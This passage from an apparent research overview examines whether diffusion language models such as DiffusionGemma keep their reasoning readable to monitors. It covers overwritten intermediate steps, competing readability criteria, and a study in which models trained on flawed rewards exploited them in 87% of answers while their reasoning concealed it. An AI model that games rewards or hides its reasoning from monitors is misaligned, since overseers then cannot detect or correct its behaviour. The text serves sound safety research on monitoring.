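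In another example, the prompt asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to give the answer before the reasoning. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was 9 at first. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. Engels and colleagues treat 9 as a mistake, but it is correct if 400 counts, because the squares of 20 through 28 are then all in range. The model may therefore have changed how it interpreted "between" instead of correcting a miscount. The finished text doesn't help settle this, because the 9 no longer appears in it.

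The model sometimes fails to correct an early answer because the answer and the words around it become fixed before the reasoning is complete. This happens more often when a different answer would have a different number of tokens, because everything after it would have to move.

The order can also make reasoning look more important than it was. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* replaced part of the model's reasoning with random tokens and measured how often the answer changed. On easier problems, the answer changed less often and tended to settle before the reasoning did, so the reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. On harder problems, the answer usually settled after the reasoning. Autoregressive models can also write reasoning that has little effect on their answers, but a record of denoising steps makes such cases easier to spot.

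DiffusionGemma often writes code out of order too. When asked for a Python function that finds a particular stretch of a list, it first wrote the outline, including the function's name, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments near the top. Engels and colleagues saw this pattern with many coding prompts, and it fits the partly out-of-order writing that Asaria and colleagues measured. The model may therefore have written a comment above the loop to describe code that was already there, and a monitor looking for the model's intentions could easily mistake that comment for a plan.

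Some drafts contain several possible texts at once. At one early step in the square-number example, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit number. A two-digit answer takes one more position, so the model was also predicting two versions of the following sentence, one shifted by a token. By the next step, the model had settled on the one-digit version. The finished text contains no sign of the alternative, and even someone with all the probabilities might struggle to work out which tokens belonged to which version.

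In this example, the two versions differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues suspected that the model could also hold two texts with different meanings, but didn't find convincing evidence. The later replication found a possible case using a prompt for a sentence that reads the same forwards and backwards, word by word. A sentence about falling leaves was more likely in the early drafts, but the probability of "All for one and one for all" gradually rose until it became the answer. Removing the second sentence's tokens from the vectors could prevent the switch, so the less likely alternative helped to determine the answer before it appeared on the canvas.

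The last case is the most relevant to monitoring, because the model used a number that never appeared in its answer. The prompt asked it to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to replace the final 3 with the word "Gold" in any number ending in 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, the model would have to write 13 as "1Gold" but still add 8 and 13 to get the next term, 21.

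DiffusionGemma sometimes solved this task by writing the 3, using it to work out the following terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. At other times, "Gold" never became the most likely token. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. The overwritten 3 is easy to guess from the instructions here, but in a harmful task, an overwritten intermediate step could be the only clear evidence of what the model was doing.

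Monitors could also read the intermediate drafts. This would take more compute, because keeping just one token per position over 12 steps produces a record 12 times as long as the answer. But the drafts might reveal more than an autoregressive model's text does, since they include guesses and alternatives that the model dropped. Nobody has yet tested whether a monitor catches more misbehaviour when it reads the drafts.

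### Would other diffusion models stay readable?

Engels and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to diffusion in general. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, which makes their content more likely to be readable. A design without this restriction could pass on vectors that don't correspond to words. Larger canvases would also leave room for longer reasoning before any text becomes final.

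*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter rule for which states count as readable. A state counts only if pretraining taught the model to produce material that people can understand at that point, and developers haven't added new kinds of output or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. LLaDA and Dream pass this test because only tokens and masks move between their steps. DiffusionGemma fails because its vectors are mixtures of embeddings instead of text, so its opaque serial depth is high under this rule.

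Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, count such mixtures as readable when a model still works with ordinary tokens and its training hasn't changed. They also expect the intermediate outputs of diffusion models to be readable, as long as training scores one denoising step at a time against real text. If training ran several steps before scoring the result, the earlier outputs would also become useful signals for later steps and might drift away from ordinary language. DiffusionGemma doesn't fully meet the one-step condition, because its final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers produced over many steps.

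The two groups are partly answering different questions. Engels and colleagues tested what one finished model does with its vectors and found little sign of hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. DiffusionGemma's design can therefore allow a lot of hidden reasoning even if the current model does very little. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and predict that these tools will work less well as models grow.

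Some evidence suggests that such tools also work on diffusion models for now. In *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, simple classifiers trained to recognise 56 concepts from Gemma 4's internal states also worked largely as intended on DiffusionGemma. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that, for models that reason in vectors instead of words, the most consistently effective monitor examined internal states while the model wrote its answer. Both results concern fairly simple signals, such as a concept or the influence of a hint, rather than long hidden plans.

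Reinforcement learning could make any chain of thought harder to read, because it rewards text that leads to a good answer, whether or not people can follow it. Korbak and colleagues warned about this for autoregressive models, and Engels and colleagues say heavy outcome-based training could make DiffusionGemma's vectors much more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues already expect diffusion models to reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, because diffusion drafts change in many places at once, and they think large amounts of reinforcement learning would widen the gap. Their measure of depth wouldn't detect this, because it is designed to ignore changes that ordinary reward training makes to the text.

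Yan and Hewitt show that a chain of thought can also become uninformative while staying readable. They trained three autoregressive models on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the reward favoured programs that passed some tests but failed others. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

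On average, the models with flawed rewards exploited the flaws in 87% of their answers, while the comparison models produced such answers 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged 18% of the exploits. In the word-limit task, the models' reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was up to three times too long. The average g-mean² score was 0.13.

The study didn't reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so a flawed reward for the final answer was enough to cause the problem. The problem doesn't depend on writing from left to right, and diffusion models that learn from flawed rewards could well develop it too. Their intermediate drafts might expose the mismatch, or might give the model another place to work out an answer that its finished reasoning doesn't explain.

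Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model examine answers from training and describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added that description to the training prompts. The models being trained began to mention the flawed reward in their reasoning, and monitorability scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Nobody has tried this on a diffusion language model.

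A direct test would be to train DiffusionGemma to reason during its denoising steps while keeping that reasoning out of the finished text, as Engels and colleagues suggest. Researchers could then check whether a monitor can detect the hidden reasoning from the final answer, from the intermediate drafts or only from the model's internal states.
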